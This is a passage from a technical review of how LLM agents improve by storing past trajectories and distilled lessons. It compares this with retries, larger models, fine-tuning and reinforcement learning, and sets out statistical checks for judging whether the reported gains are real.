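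IBM's system also produced a wrong rule that many episodes seemed to support. Some AppWorld services return long lists one page at a time, and the rule was to keep requesting pages until one had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it took the first page of five items to be the last and missed the rest. The team corrected the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty. Success on the hardest tasks then rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

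The number of episodes behind a lesson shows how often the model drew that conclusion, but not whether it was right. The number would be even less reliable in a system that keeps learning, because each time the agent followed a mistaken rule, it could reproduce the error and add to the count. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not leave such a system unattended without a signal of whether its lessons are correct or out of date.

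Results in the products are more modest. In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, lessons raised GLM-5.3-Flash's score on AppWorld from 87.8% to 93.2%, but used 36% more tokens per task. GPT-4.1 rose from 71.0% to 72.4%, which was within the noise. An earlier test had found no significant effect, and the team later discovered that a bug had kept the agent from saving new lessons. In another product, an agent submitted an expense claim with a receipt in an unsupported image format, and had to convert the receipt and submit the claim again. A lesson from that attempt later led the agent to convert another employee's receipt before submitting the claim, although that receipt was in a different format.

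### Matching the store to the task

Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL's trajectories and rules separately. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 55% of tasks with trajectories alone and 50% with rules alone. In HotpotQA, where it answers questions by searching Wikipedia, it scored 31% with trajectories and 36% with rules. Their explanation is that ALFWorld's household tasks depend on particular sequences of actions, which an agent can copy, while each HotpotQA question needs its own line of reasoning and benefits more from general guidelines. Using both trajectories and rules gave the best result in each case.

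Lessons have a clearer advantage when the store has no trajectories close to the new task. Zhao and colleagues took rules distilled from HotpotQA and had GPT-4 adapt them to FEVER, a benchmark for checking factual claims, using examples of the new task. The agent received the adapted rules but no HotpotQA trajectories, and its success rate rose from 63% to 70%. It rose only two points when GPT-4 adapted the rules without seeing those examples.

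The type of task also affects which attempts are worth learning from. In Allard and colleagues' experiments, lessons from failures worked best for finding information, raising success from 53.6% to 67.9%, probably because they ruled out unproductive searches. Lessons from successes worked best for carrying out a series of actions, raising success from 43.1% to 52.1%. The first comparison used only 28 tasks and the second 48, each with three runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

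If an agent has a weak backbone model and no reliable way to check its lessons, it is safer to keep trajectories and limit any lesson to a single task. An agent with a strong model and widely varied tasks can benefit from a large store of specific lessons, if someone can find and correct the bad ones.

Keeping the trajectories makes sense even when the agent uses only lessons, because a better model can later write better lessons from them. On HotpotQA, the ExpeL agent solved 39% of questions with rules written by GPT-4 and 32% with rules written by GPT-3.5. If the system also links each lesson to its source, as Fang and colleagues' system does, a person can trace a bad lesson back to the attempt that produced it.

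## Comparing the gain with other ways to improve an agent

Sarukkai and colleagues ran Traj-Bootstrap with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, and averaged their results over five random seeds. Their baseline agent used the same model, prompts and retrieval, but its store never grew beyond the seed examples. Both agents got one attempt at each held-out task.

| Environment | Seed examples only | Grown store | Extra test tasks solved | Reduction in failures |
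|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 89% | about 21 of 134 | 59% |
| InterCode-SQL | 75% | 79% | about 9 of 234 | 16% |
| Wordcraft | 55% | 64% | about 45 of 500 | 20% |

The gain in ALFWorld may be large partly because the baseline had so few examples to draw on. It had three seed examples per task type and each prompt held six, so at least half of the examples in every prompt showed a different type of task from the one the agent was attempting. A few dozen successes are enough to fix this, which would help explain why the first 100 training tasks brought 11 of the 16 points. In Wordcraft, the harness retrieves ten examples but the baseline had only four, so some of the gain could come from having more examples in the prompt, whatever their quality.

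Two other figures in the paper make the gains look larger than they were. When Sarukkai and colleagues compare their method with a larger model, they credit Traj-Bootstrap with a 20-point gain in ALFWorld. It was the curated version that gained 20 points, from 73% to 93%, while the plain version gained 16. An appendix table also gives the InterCode-SQL baseline as 54%, which would make the gain 25 points instead of 4. The table's caption gives 74% and the main results give 75%, so the 54% is almost certainly a typing error.

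### More attempts at each task

The simplest alternative is to let the baseline agent try again. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts.

| Agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed examples, 1 attempt | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Seed examples, 2 attempts | 87% | 78% | 62% |
| Seed examples, 3 attempts | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| Seed examples, 4 attempts | 94% | 81% | 66% |
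| Seed examples, 5 attempts | 96% | 82% | 72% |
| Grown store, 1 attempt | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Grown store with both kinds of curation, 1 attempt | 93% | 82% | 69% |

One attempt with the grown store is worth two or three with the seed examples. But the second and third attempts achieve less than one might expect. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

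and two attempts in ALFWorld would solve 1 − 0.27² = 93% of tasks. The measured figure was 87%. The gap is wider in InterCode-SQL (94% expected, 78% measured) and in Wordcraft (80% and 62%). Failures therefore cluster on certain tasks. When the agent failed an ALFWorld task, a second attempt succeeded about half of the time, but in InterCode-SQL it succeeded only 12% of the time and in Wordcraft 16%.

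The clustering is partly predictable. Sarukkai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict success from only the goal and the first observation. Given one solved and one failed task, the classifier assigned the solved task a higher probability of success 77% of the time in InterCode-SQL and 71% in Wordcraft.

The table may understate the benefit of retrying, because the team ran the model at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and at such a low setting a second attempt will often repeat the first. The last Wordcraft figure also looks odd, because the gains from successive further attempts are 7, 2, 2 and then 6 points. Each further attempt should on average add less than the one before, since the remaining tasks are the harder ones. The comparison with five attempts in Wordcraft is therefore best left aside.

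Retrying only works if there is a way to recognize a successful attempt and the agent can start afresh after a failed one. For example, an agent can't simply start again after sending a payment to the wrong person. Traj-Bootstrap also needs a success signal, but only while it collects trajectories, so a designer can later use the agent where success can't be checked.

If a success check is available during use, retrying is hard to beat on compute. An agent that stops at its first success and makes at most three attempts needs an average of 1 + 0.27 + 0.13 = 1.4 attempts per ALFWorld task, and it solves 92%. Growing the store took 3,500 attempts, which equals the extra 0.4 attempts per task over 8,750 tasks. Failed attempts tend to be long, so the true break-even point is probably lower, but still likely thousands of tasks.

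### A larger model

With only the seed examples, GPT-4o solved 88% of the ALFWorld tasks. In their abstract, Sarukkai and colleagues write that their improvements exceed those from upgrading GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o. This claim rests on one environment, where their method scored 89% against GPT-4o's 88%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 134. They report no GPT-4o results for InterCode-SQL or Wordcraft, and none for GPT-4o with a grown store. It is fair to conclude that in ALFWorld, growing the store helped about as much as upgrading the model.

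The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models still gain from their own experience. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 89% of the ALFWorld tasks without examples and 94% with examples retrieved from its own earlier attempts. A few seed examples might have produced some of that gain. For coding agents, *REM* (2026) reports that the same memory that helped mid-level agents hurt the strongest ones. Simply adding past experience to the prompt did not change the success rate, even when the researchers made sure it was the right experience. Such a record may add little to what a strong model can already do, but it still lengthens the prompt.

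Good examples can nevertheless make a small model better than a larger one that has none. Without examples, GPT-4.1 solved 75% of ALFWorld tasks and 51% of AppWorld tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, which costs a fifth as much per token, solved 87% and 55% when it retrieved Sonnet's trajectories, at less than half the cost per task. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on science questions, where a 4-billion-parameter model with a memory outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model without one. In both studies the experience came from a bigger model than the one that used it, so these results are better evidence for borrowing experience than for self-improvement.

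### Hand engineering

AutoManual, a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues, relies on more preparation by people. In ALFWorld, its code adds the agent's location and what it is holding to every observation, so the agent doesn't have to work these out from its history. It also supplies ready-made functions, including one that goes through a list of places, opens any that are closed, and stops when it finds the object. This function prevents the bad habit seen in the knife run. The system then writes a manual of rules from its experience with 36 training tasks.

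AutoManual solved 91% of the ALFWorld tasks when it combined GPT-4-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, but only 72% with GPT-4o-mini alone, which is no better than the seed-example baseline. Traj-Bootstrap solved 89%, or 93% with curation, without help from a stronger model. But it needed far more training tasks. After 100, it solved 84%, still below the 91% that AutoManual reached with 36. The hand-built AutoManual looks like the better choice when training tasks are scarce and a stronger model is available.

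Sarukkai and colleagues also compare their method with AutoGuide, which learns rules from experience. AutoGuide reached 79% after 100 training tasks, but it used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the rules themselves.

For InterCode-SQL, the benchmark's creators wrote an agent with a long custom prompt, which explains the task and advises looking at the tables before writing a query. It solved 73% of the questions. When it also received the relevant parts of the database schema, the description of the tables and their columns, it solved 84%. The grown store reached 79%, and the curated one 82%. (The custom prompt also describes a score after every command, while the agent with the store could submit only one answer, so the two agents may not have faced quite the same task.)

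The schema result suggests that the store helped in this environment by giving the agent information about the database. The training and test questions share databases, so a retrieved trajectory often contains the names of the tables the agent needs. Someone who runs a database can usually paste its schema into the prompt, which takes much less work than running 800 training attempts and helps slightly more. So it makes sense to read some failed attempts before growing a store, to check whether the agent lacks information that a person could just give it.

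### Fine-tuning on the same trajectories

Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the trajectories from their curated stores. The fine-tuned agent, which had no examples in its prompt, did better than the agent that retrieved the same trajectories on ALFWorld (96% of tasks solved, compared with 93%) and Wordcraft (74%, compared with 69%), but worse on InterCode-SQL (79%, compared with 82%). The best store for Wordcraft reached 72%, which reduces the gap there to two points.

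A plausible explanation for this pattern is that InterCode-SQL has the fewest training tasks, and its answers depend on details of particular databases, which a retrieved example can supply word for word. The other two environments, by contrast, have thousands of training tasks and reward general habits, such as looking for objects in likely places, which training can build into the weights.

Fine-tuning can also fail outright. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on Sonnet's trajectories and got 94% in ALFWorld, 7 points more than with retrieval. But they never got fine-tuning to work in AppWorld. The commercial fine-tuning services failed on their data, and an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, appeared to train normally but solved none of the tasks. Retrieval worked in AppWorld with the same trajectories.

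The difference is larger when the test includes task types absent from training. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on three of ALFWorld's six task types and tested them on all six. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The trajectories again came from a scripted expert. The table shows success rates for Ministral 3-8B.

| Method | Task types in the training data | New task types |
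|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain retrieved examples | 97.3% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning was far better than retrieval on familiar task types and worse on new ones. The comparison on new types favors retrieval because the store contained examples of them and the training data did not. Still, being able to add examples of a new kind of task without retraining the model is a real advantage of a store. Training the model to use retrieved examples gave the best result, beating fine-tuning alone on new task types for all four models in ALFWorld and three of the four in ScienceWorld.

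### Learning in the prompt or in the weights

None of these experiments compares the two ways of learning in an agent that learns from its own attempts as it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks. The tasks were fixing problems in one software project, managing files in AppWorld, taking measurements in ScienceWorld, and correcting queries to one financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, was scored on them, and only then learned from them.

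To learn in the prompt, the agent kept one successful attempt per task, in full, until it had used up the space set aside for examples. It did no retrieval. To learn in the weights, it used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the attempts at a task with one another. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_16) / 16.

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and the reward is 1 or 0, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task.

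| Environment | No learning | Weights (GRPO) | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| AppWorld files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| ScienceWorld measurements | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

In-context learning brought more than twice the gain of GRPO. Combining the two added another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages. However, the setting favors in-context learning, because each run had only 21 to 44 tasks, and a single example can teach an agent how an interface works, while training changes behavior gradually. GRPO matched in-context learning only on the financial database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment. With thousands of tasks, the ranking could be different.

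The examples also changed how the agent worked. It looked up documentation and explored less, because the examples already contained that information, and its attempts became shorter. But it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In an AppWorld task that involved splitting a $119 bill among four people, an agent with examples in its prompt asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted at once. An agent also trained with GRPO asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with examples alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that training on rewards corrects shortcuts that the examples encourage, but they have not shown that the extra checks cause the higher success rate.

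On questions with a single answer, training improved accuracy much more than adding a memory did. Liu and colleagues built up a memory for Qwen3-8B on science questions while keeping its weights fixed, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Training with GRPO and no memory reached 69.4%. The best result, 77.2%, came from a method that uses the memory only during training, to help the model produce better targets for itself. The model went through the same questions many times, so it received much more training than in Mirtaheri and colleagues' short runs. Multiple-choice questions also involve no commands or procedures that an example could show.

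An agent may also lose its gains when its tasks change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B learn to use tools, then answer questions about finance, then about biology. One method, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Of the eight methods tested, only a training method that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. A store of trajectories should lose less than a single prompt, because it keeps the finance examples and the harness can retrieve them for later finance questions, but the study did not test one.

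### Who pays, and when

Sarukkai and colleagues spent about $3,000 on calls to OpenAI's models, making roughly 2 million calls for ALFWorld, 500,000 for Wordcraft and 200,000 for InterCode-SQL. These totals cover many repeated runs, so building a single store costs much less. If each of 3,500 attempts took 33 calls, as the knife run did, the total would be 115,500 calls. At the average price per call, that is about $130, or $640 for the five parallel agents that curation requires.

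After that, the main cost comes from longer prompts. In Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, adding examples increased GPT-4.1-mini's input at each step from about 1,500 tokens to about 5,200, but reduced the number of steps per task from 27 to 12. The cost per attempt rose from 1.8 to 2.6 cents, while the cost per solved task fell from about 10 cents to 3 because far more attempts succeeded.

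The alternatives place their costs differently, and this often decides which one is suitable.

| Method | Cost before use | Cost in use | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a store | Training attempts with a success signal | Longer prompts | Many similar tasks will follow, and nobody can check each result |
| More attempts | None | Extra attempts and a check on each | Checks are cheap and failures do no harm |
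| A larger model | None | A higher price for every call | There are few tasks, or they vary widely |
| Hand engineering | People's time | Little | The agent lacks something that a person can easily supply |
| Fine-tuning | Training attempts and the training itself | Short prompts | Tasks are numerous and stable, and the model will stay in use |

A system can also combine several of these. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini propose three actions at each step, with Sonnet's trajectories as examples. If the three agreed, the agent carried out the action. Otherwise, Sonnet chose what to do. In ALFWorld, Sonnet had to choose at only 4% of steps, and the system solved 96% of the tasks for 2.4 cents each, compared with 89% for 5.9 cents for Sonnet alone. Collecting the 500 trajectories had cost $29.50, which the savings covered after 843 tasks. In AppWorld, the three actions agreed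 less often, and Sonnet chose at 22% of steps. The combined system solved 66% of the tasks, compared with 55% for the small model with examples and 83% for Sonnet alone.

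## Checking that a reported improvement is real

An agent can do better after building a store of successful trajectories even if the store didn't cause the improvement. The baseline may have been weak, or the agent may have had a lucky run. The steps below test for such explanations, roughly in order of how much wasted effort they save.

Much of the evidence for the first three steps comes from *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026), which retested two methods that store lessons, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The tests used three web-task benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The agent attempts the tasks in sequence and updates its store after each one, and its score is the share of tasks it solves along the way. GPT-5-mini both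 ran the agent and wrote the lessons. It received the benchmark's own evaluation of each attempt, so a mistaken model judge can't explain the results.

### Start from a strong baseline

The baseline and the agent with the store should use the same backbone and harness, which should be as good as what a developer would use today. Ye and colleagues' agent solved 54.8% of the WebArena tasks without a store. An earlier agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 36.3% of the same tasks with Agent Workflow Memory and 32.7% without it. On a subset of 684 tasks, Ye and colleagues' agent solved 55.3% without a store, slightly more than the 53.9% that Ouyang and colleagues had reported for ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

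From this higher starting point, the two methods added little. On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points and Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.7. On the other two benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

The newer backbone only partly explains the smaller gain. When Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own harness, the success rate rose 2 points, from 49.0% to 51.0%, compared with 7 points in the original study. The two studies used somewhat different sets of tasks, but a better harness may also have made some of ReasoningBank's lessons unnecessary.

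A strong baseline for testing a store of trajectories also needs enough examples to fill the prompt. Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld comparison would have been fairer with three more human-written examples per task type.

### Repeat the whole run

Each repetition of the experiment should rebuild the store from scratch. Testing one finished store several times measures how much results vary because of randomness in the model's answers, but not how much they vary with which attempts happened to enter the store.

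Ye and colleagues ran each setup three times. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without a store and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On the 48 tasks that involve several sites, the gap grew from 2.1 points to 10.4, or from one task to five. Across 12 groups of tasks and both methods, the team found that the standard deviation between runs was higher with a store than without one in 17 of 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them.

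Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, though. If the stores had no effect on variability and the results followed a normal distribution, about 7 of the 24 cases would show an increase of more than half by chance. Further runs partly support the finding. With six runs, ReasoningBank had the larger standard deviation in five of WebArena's six groups, but in only 7 of 12 cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a store doesn't always make results less stable, but single runs were unreliable with every model. With GPT-OSS-120B, two runs of the same ReasoningBank setup on the Reddit tasks differed by 13.2 points.

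To compare two sets of runs, Ye and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its estimated error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average success rate, s the standard deviation across runs and n the number of runs. For ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena, the test gave p = 0.23. This means that if the store made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in 23% of such experiments. With six runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

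Repeated runs need not be expensive. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, so nine passes cost about $225, plus a little for writing and reading the lessons.

### Shuffle the tasks

Benchmarks often list easy tasks first. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent without a store solves about 75% of tasks at the start and less than 40% after task 150. An agent that learns in this order can collect good lessons before it reaches the difficult tasks. Users won't sort their requests by difficulty, so Ye and colleagues also tried two random orders.

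| Benchmark and method | No store | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena into an average loss of 4.5. An agent without a store treats each task separately, so the order doesn't affect its expected score. A useless but harmless store would have left success at about the same level, so ReasoningBank's lessons must have done harm. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank still scored slightly higher than the agent without a store in every order. Other backbones also did worse with ReasoningBank on the shuffled WebArena tasks. GPT-OSS-120B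 solved 37.0% with it and 40.6% without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 48.0% with it and 49.0% without.

Ye and colleagues read a sample of the stored lessons to find out what had gone wrong. They blame underspecification, meaning that the model writing the lessons had too little information about the environment or about what each task required. For example, it recommended using a site's API, an interface for programs, when the agent could only use a browser. It also recommended asking the user for confirmation when there was no user to reply, so an agent following this advice could wait until it ran out of time.

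Vague tasks and faulty grading led to irrelevant lessons. One task on a shopping site was "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard, but it gave medical advice, failed, and stored a lesson about asking patients for more details. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The grading program expected "0" and marked the answer wrong, so the model wrote a lesson about checking the customer's other accounts.

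In the map tasks, one success led the agent to reuse an unreliable method. The site sometimes failed to display a route, so the agent estimated the driving distance by multiplying the straight-line distance by 1.3. It used this estimate to conclude, correctly, that a university was less than an hour's drive from an airport. The grading program checked only for the word "yes", so the method entered the store as a success. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent retrieved the method in later tasks, which helps explain why identical runs diverged. A store of whole trajectories would have included this attempt too.

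Ye and colleagues then gave the model that writes ReasoningBank's lessons three additions: the grading criteria, a record of failed clicks and entries, and instructions to avoid suggesting actions the agent couldn't carry out. With all three, success on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss. The average deficit relative to the agent with no store shrank from about 4.5 points to 2.5. Most of the loss remains unexplained, and real users seldom supply grading criteria.

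They did not test whether shuffling the tasks harms a store of raw trajectories. They report results for Synapse, which retrieves whole trajectories, only on SCUBA in the default order. It solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 29.7% without a store and 31.1% with ReasoningBank. If the first tasks are hard, the effect on a store of successes may be different, because failed attempts would leave it nearly empty instead of filling it with mistaken lessons.

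### Freeze the store and test it on new tasks

A score averaged over a stream of tasks mixes results from when the store of trajectories was nearly empty with results from when it was full. An evaluator can measure how useful the store is at a given point by freezing a copy of it and testing the agent with that copy on held-out tasks. Repeating this at several points, which is called process-level evaluation, shows when an improvement appears and whether later experience undoes it.

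Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, built a benchmark for this purpose from simulated trading tasks, using real and generated price data. An agent has five learning episodes, and the evaluator freezes its store before the first and after each one, which gives six checkpoints. At each checkpoint, two comparisons use the same held-out episodes:

gain = average of (score with the store − score of an agent that never learns)

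store effect = average of (score with the store − score with the store switched off)

The second comparison checks whether the agent's advantage depends on what it has stored. The table shows results after the fifth episode, in the benchmark's own units. "Similar episodes" have new prices and settings, while "changed episodes" also present the information differently or involve different opponents. The first method puts unsummarized recent histories into the prompt, and the others write and revise instructions called skills.

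| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, changed episodes | Store effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent histories | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 |
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 |

All four methods appear to work on similar episodes, but only SkillBoost also helped on changed ones. Switching off the store in SkillOpt and SkillGrad made almost no difference on average, which gives little reason to credit their stores with the gain.

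Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents forget. They had an agent learn from two episodes of one kind and then three of other kinds, and compared its scores on the first kind before and after the last three episodes. The agent that never learns had nothing to forget, yet its score fell in 23.6% of cases. Without this comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken ordinary noise for forgetting. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 in the worst tenth of cases compared with 7.5 for the agent that never learns.

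An agent can also learn something useful that isn't reflected in the task score. Huang and colleagues test this by giving an agent a past record that contains a known mistake, followed by up to nine unrelated records. They then place the agent in a new attempt, just before a similar mistake could occur, and measure how often it avoids the mistake. In a set of difficult text adventures with Qwen3-32B, the ReMem system raised this rate from 30.1% to 43.1%, while the average task score rose only from 23.5% to 23.8%. In a validation check, 81.8% of the measure's automatic verdicts were correct.

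The design also lets researchers vary the number of unrelated records between the lesson and the test. For most methods, agents avoided fewer mistakes after nine unrelated records than after none. When the lesson came from a different game and the test followed immediately, every learning method scored below the plain agent, even though the learning agents still avoided some of the mistakes. They had apparently applied a lesson from one game too rigidly in another.

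### Compare the gain with its margin of error

The smallest of Sarukkai and colleagues' gains was on the 234 test questions of InterCode-SQL, where success rose from 75% to 79%. If an agent's true success rate is p, its measured rate on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.028 for the baseline and 0.027 for the agent with the grown store. If the agents had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

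√(0.028² + 0.027²) = 0.039.

The gain of 0.04 is then about one standard error. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 3.4 standard errors for the gain in ALFWorld and 2.9 for Wordcraft, so those gains are much less likely to be due to chance.

This estimate is too cautious, because both agents answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both agents and some are hard for both, and neither kind affects the difference between them. A paired comparison takes this into account:

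Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two agents' results on a question. The more the agents tend to solve the same questions, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. In practice, only the questions on which they disagree matter. If one agent alone solves a share b and the other alone solves a share c, the standard error of the difference is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

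The next table uses invented counts to show how much this can change. In each row, the agent with the grown store solves nine more questions than the baseline, a gain of 3.8 points. The first row is roughly what we would expect if the agents' successes were unrelated.

| Solved only with the grown store | Solved only by the baseline | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 37 | 3.9 points | 1.0 |
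| 27 | 18 | 2.9 points | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.6 points | 2.4 |

Only the last row would count as a significant improvement by the usual standard of about two standard errors. Anyone who has both agents' results for each question can work out which case applies. Without those results, one can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. For InterCode-SQL that is 0.028, which makes the gain about 1.4 standard errors.

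Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error further, but only the part Wang calls prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. It doesn't reduce data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of possible questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

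Sarukkai and colleagues report a margin of ±0.01 for both InterCode-SQL scores. This presumably reflects variation between runs. If so, the store probably did help on these 234 questions, but it is less certain that it would help as much on 234 different ones.

Many InterCode-SQL questions share a database, and related questions add to the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever practical, and clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. Clustered standard errors account for the overlap in evidence between questions about the same database, so they are usually larger than unclustered ones.

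Comparing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. Sarukkai and colleagues tested five versions of their agent, which allows ten pairwise comparisons in each environment. If the versions did not differ and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one comparison passed the 0.05 threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that a claim that one model beats another needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Lin and colleagues applied such a correction when they tested whether agents could revise an outdated rule, and none of the apparent improvements remained significant.

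### Use tasks the model can't already know

Most benchmarks use familiar settings such as kitchens and online shops, and the backbone model's training data may include the benchmark itself. An agent that improves at these tasks may have learned something new, or its examples may have helped the model use what it had already learned in training.

To separate the two, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, each with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. In each of three independent trials, an agent plays the 15 normal games five times each and the five hardest games ten times each, and can carry experience from one episode to the next. Ten of the games repeat the same situation every time, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the same rules.

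The benchmark reports each agent's best score, average score and two measures of improvement. A score of 100 is a reference score for the game. Learning gain is the average score over the last few episodes minus the average over the first few. It uses two episodes at each end of a five-episode game and three at each end of a ten-episode game. Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the scores. If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, its learning gain is 65 − 25 = 40 and its learning slope is 13 points per episode.

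Recent models learned a good deal in these games. In a common harness, OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) and a learning gain of 23.0, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and gained 23.8. Qwen 3.8 Max gained the most, 25.2, with a lower average of 51.1. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 and gained 9.2. Strong models can therefore still learn from experience, even though the gains on WebArena were small. They may have had less left to learn there, or the stored lessons may have been poor.

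Li and colleagues also compared ways of keeping experience while holding the backbone fixed. With "raw histories", the harness puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt and drops the oldest only when space runs out. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode.

| Method | Kimi K3: average | Gain | Slope | Opus 5: average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
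| No memory between episodes | 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Raw histories | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | 8.3 | 2.59 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 2.85 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 37.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 |

With Kimi K3, raw histories had the highest gain and slope and shared the highest average. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest average, while the gains from raw histories, Reflexion and ReasoningBank were nearly equal. Each of those gains is uncertain by about two points, so their order means little.

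The first row shows the agent without memory, which is the baseline for the other rows. Such an agent can't learn between episodes, yet Opus 5 got worse by 5.1 points. Its decline was steeper in the games whose situation changes, so the later situations may have been harder. Compared with this baseline, raw histories added 16.6 points with Kimi K3 and 16.5 with Opus 5. The ranking changed between the two models because ReasoningBank and EvoTest did much better with Opus 5, which fits the earlier evidence that strong models write more useful lessons.

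A lesson that is too broad can do harm. In one run of a game about making gems, EvoTest with Opus 5 tried to combine jade and opal and got worthless slag. Its new instructions ruled out a class of combinations it had never tried, including one that works, and its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791. With the raw record in the prompt, the agent could have seen that only one combination had failed.

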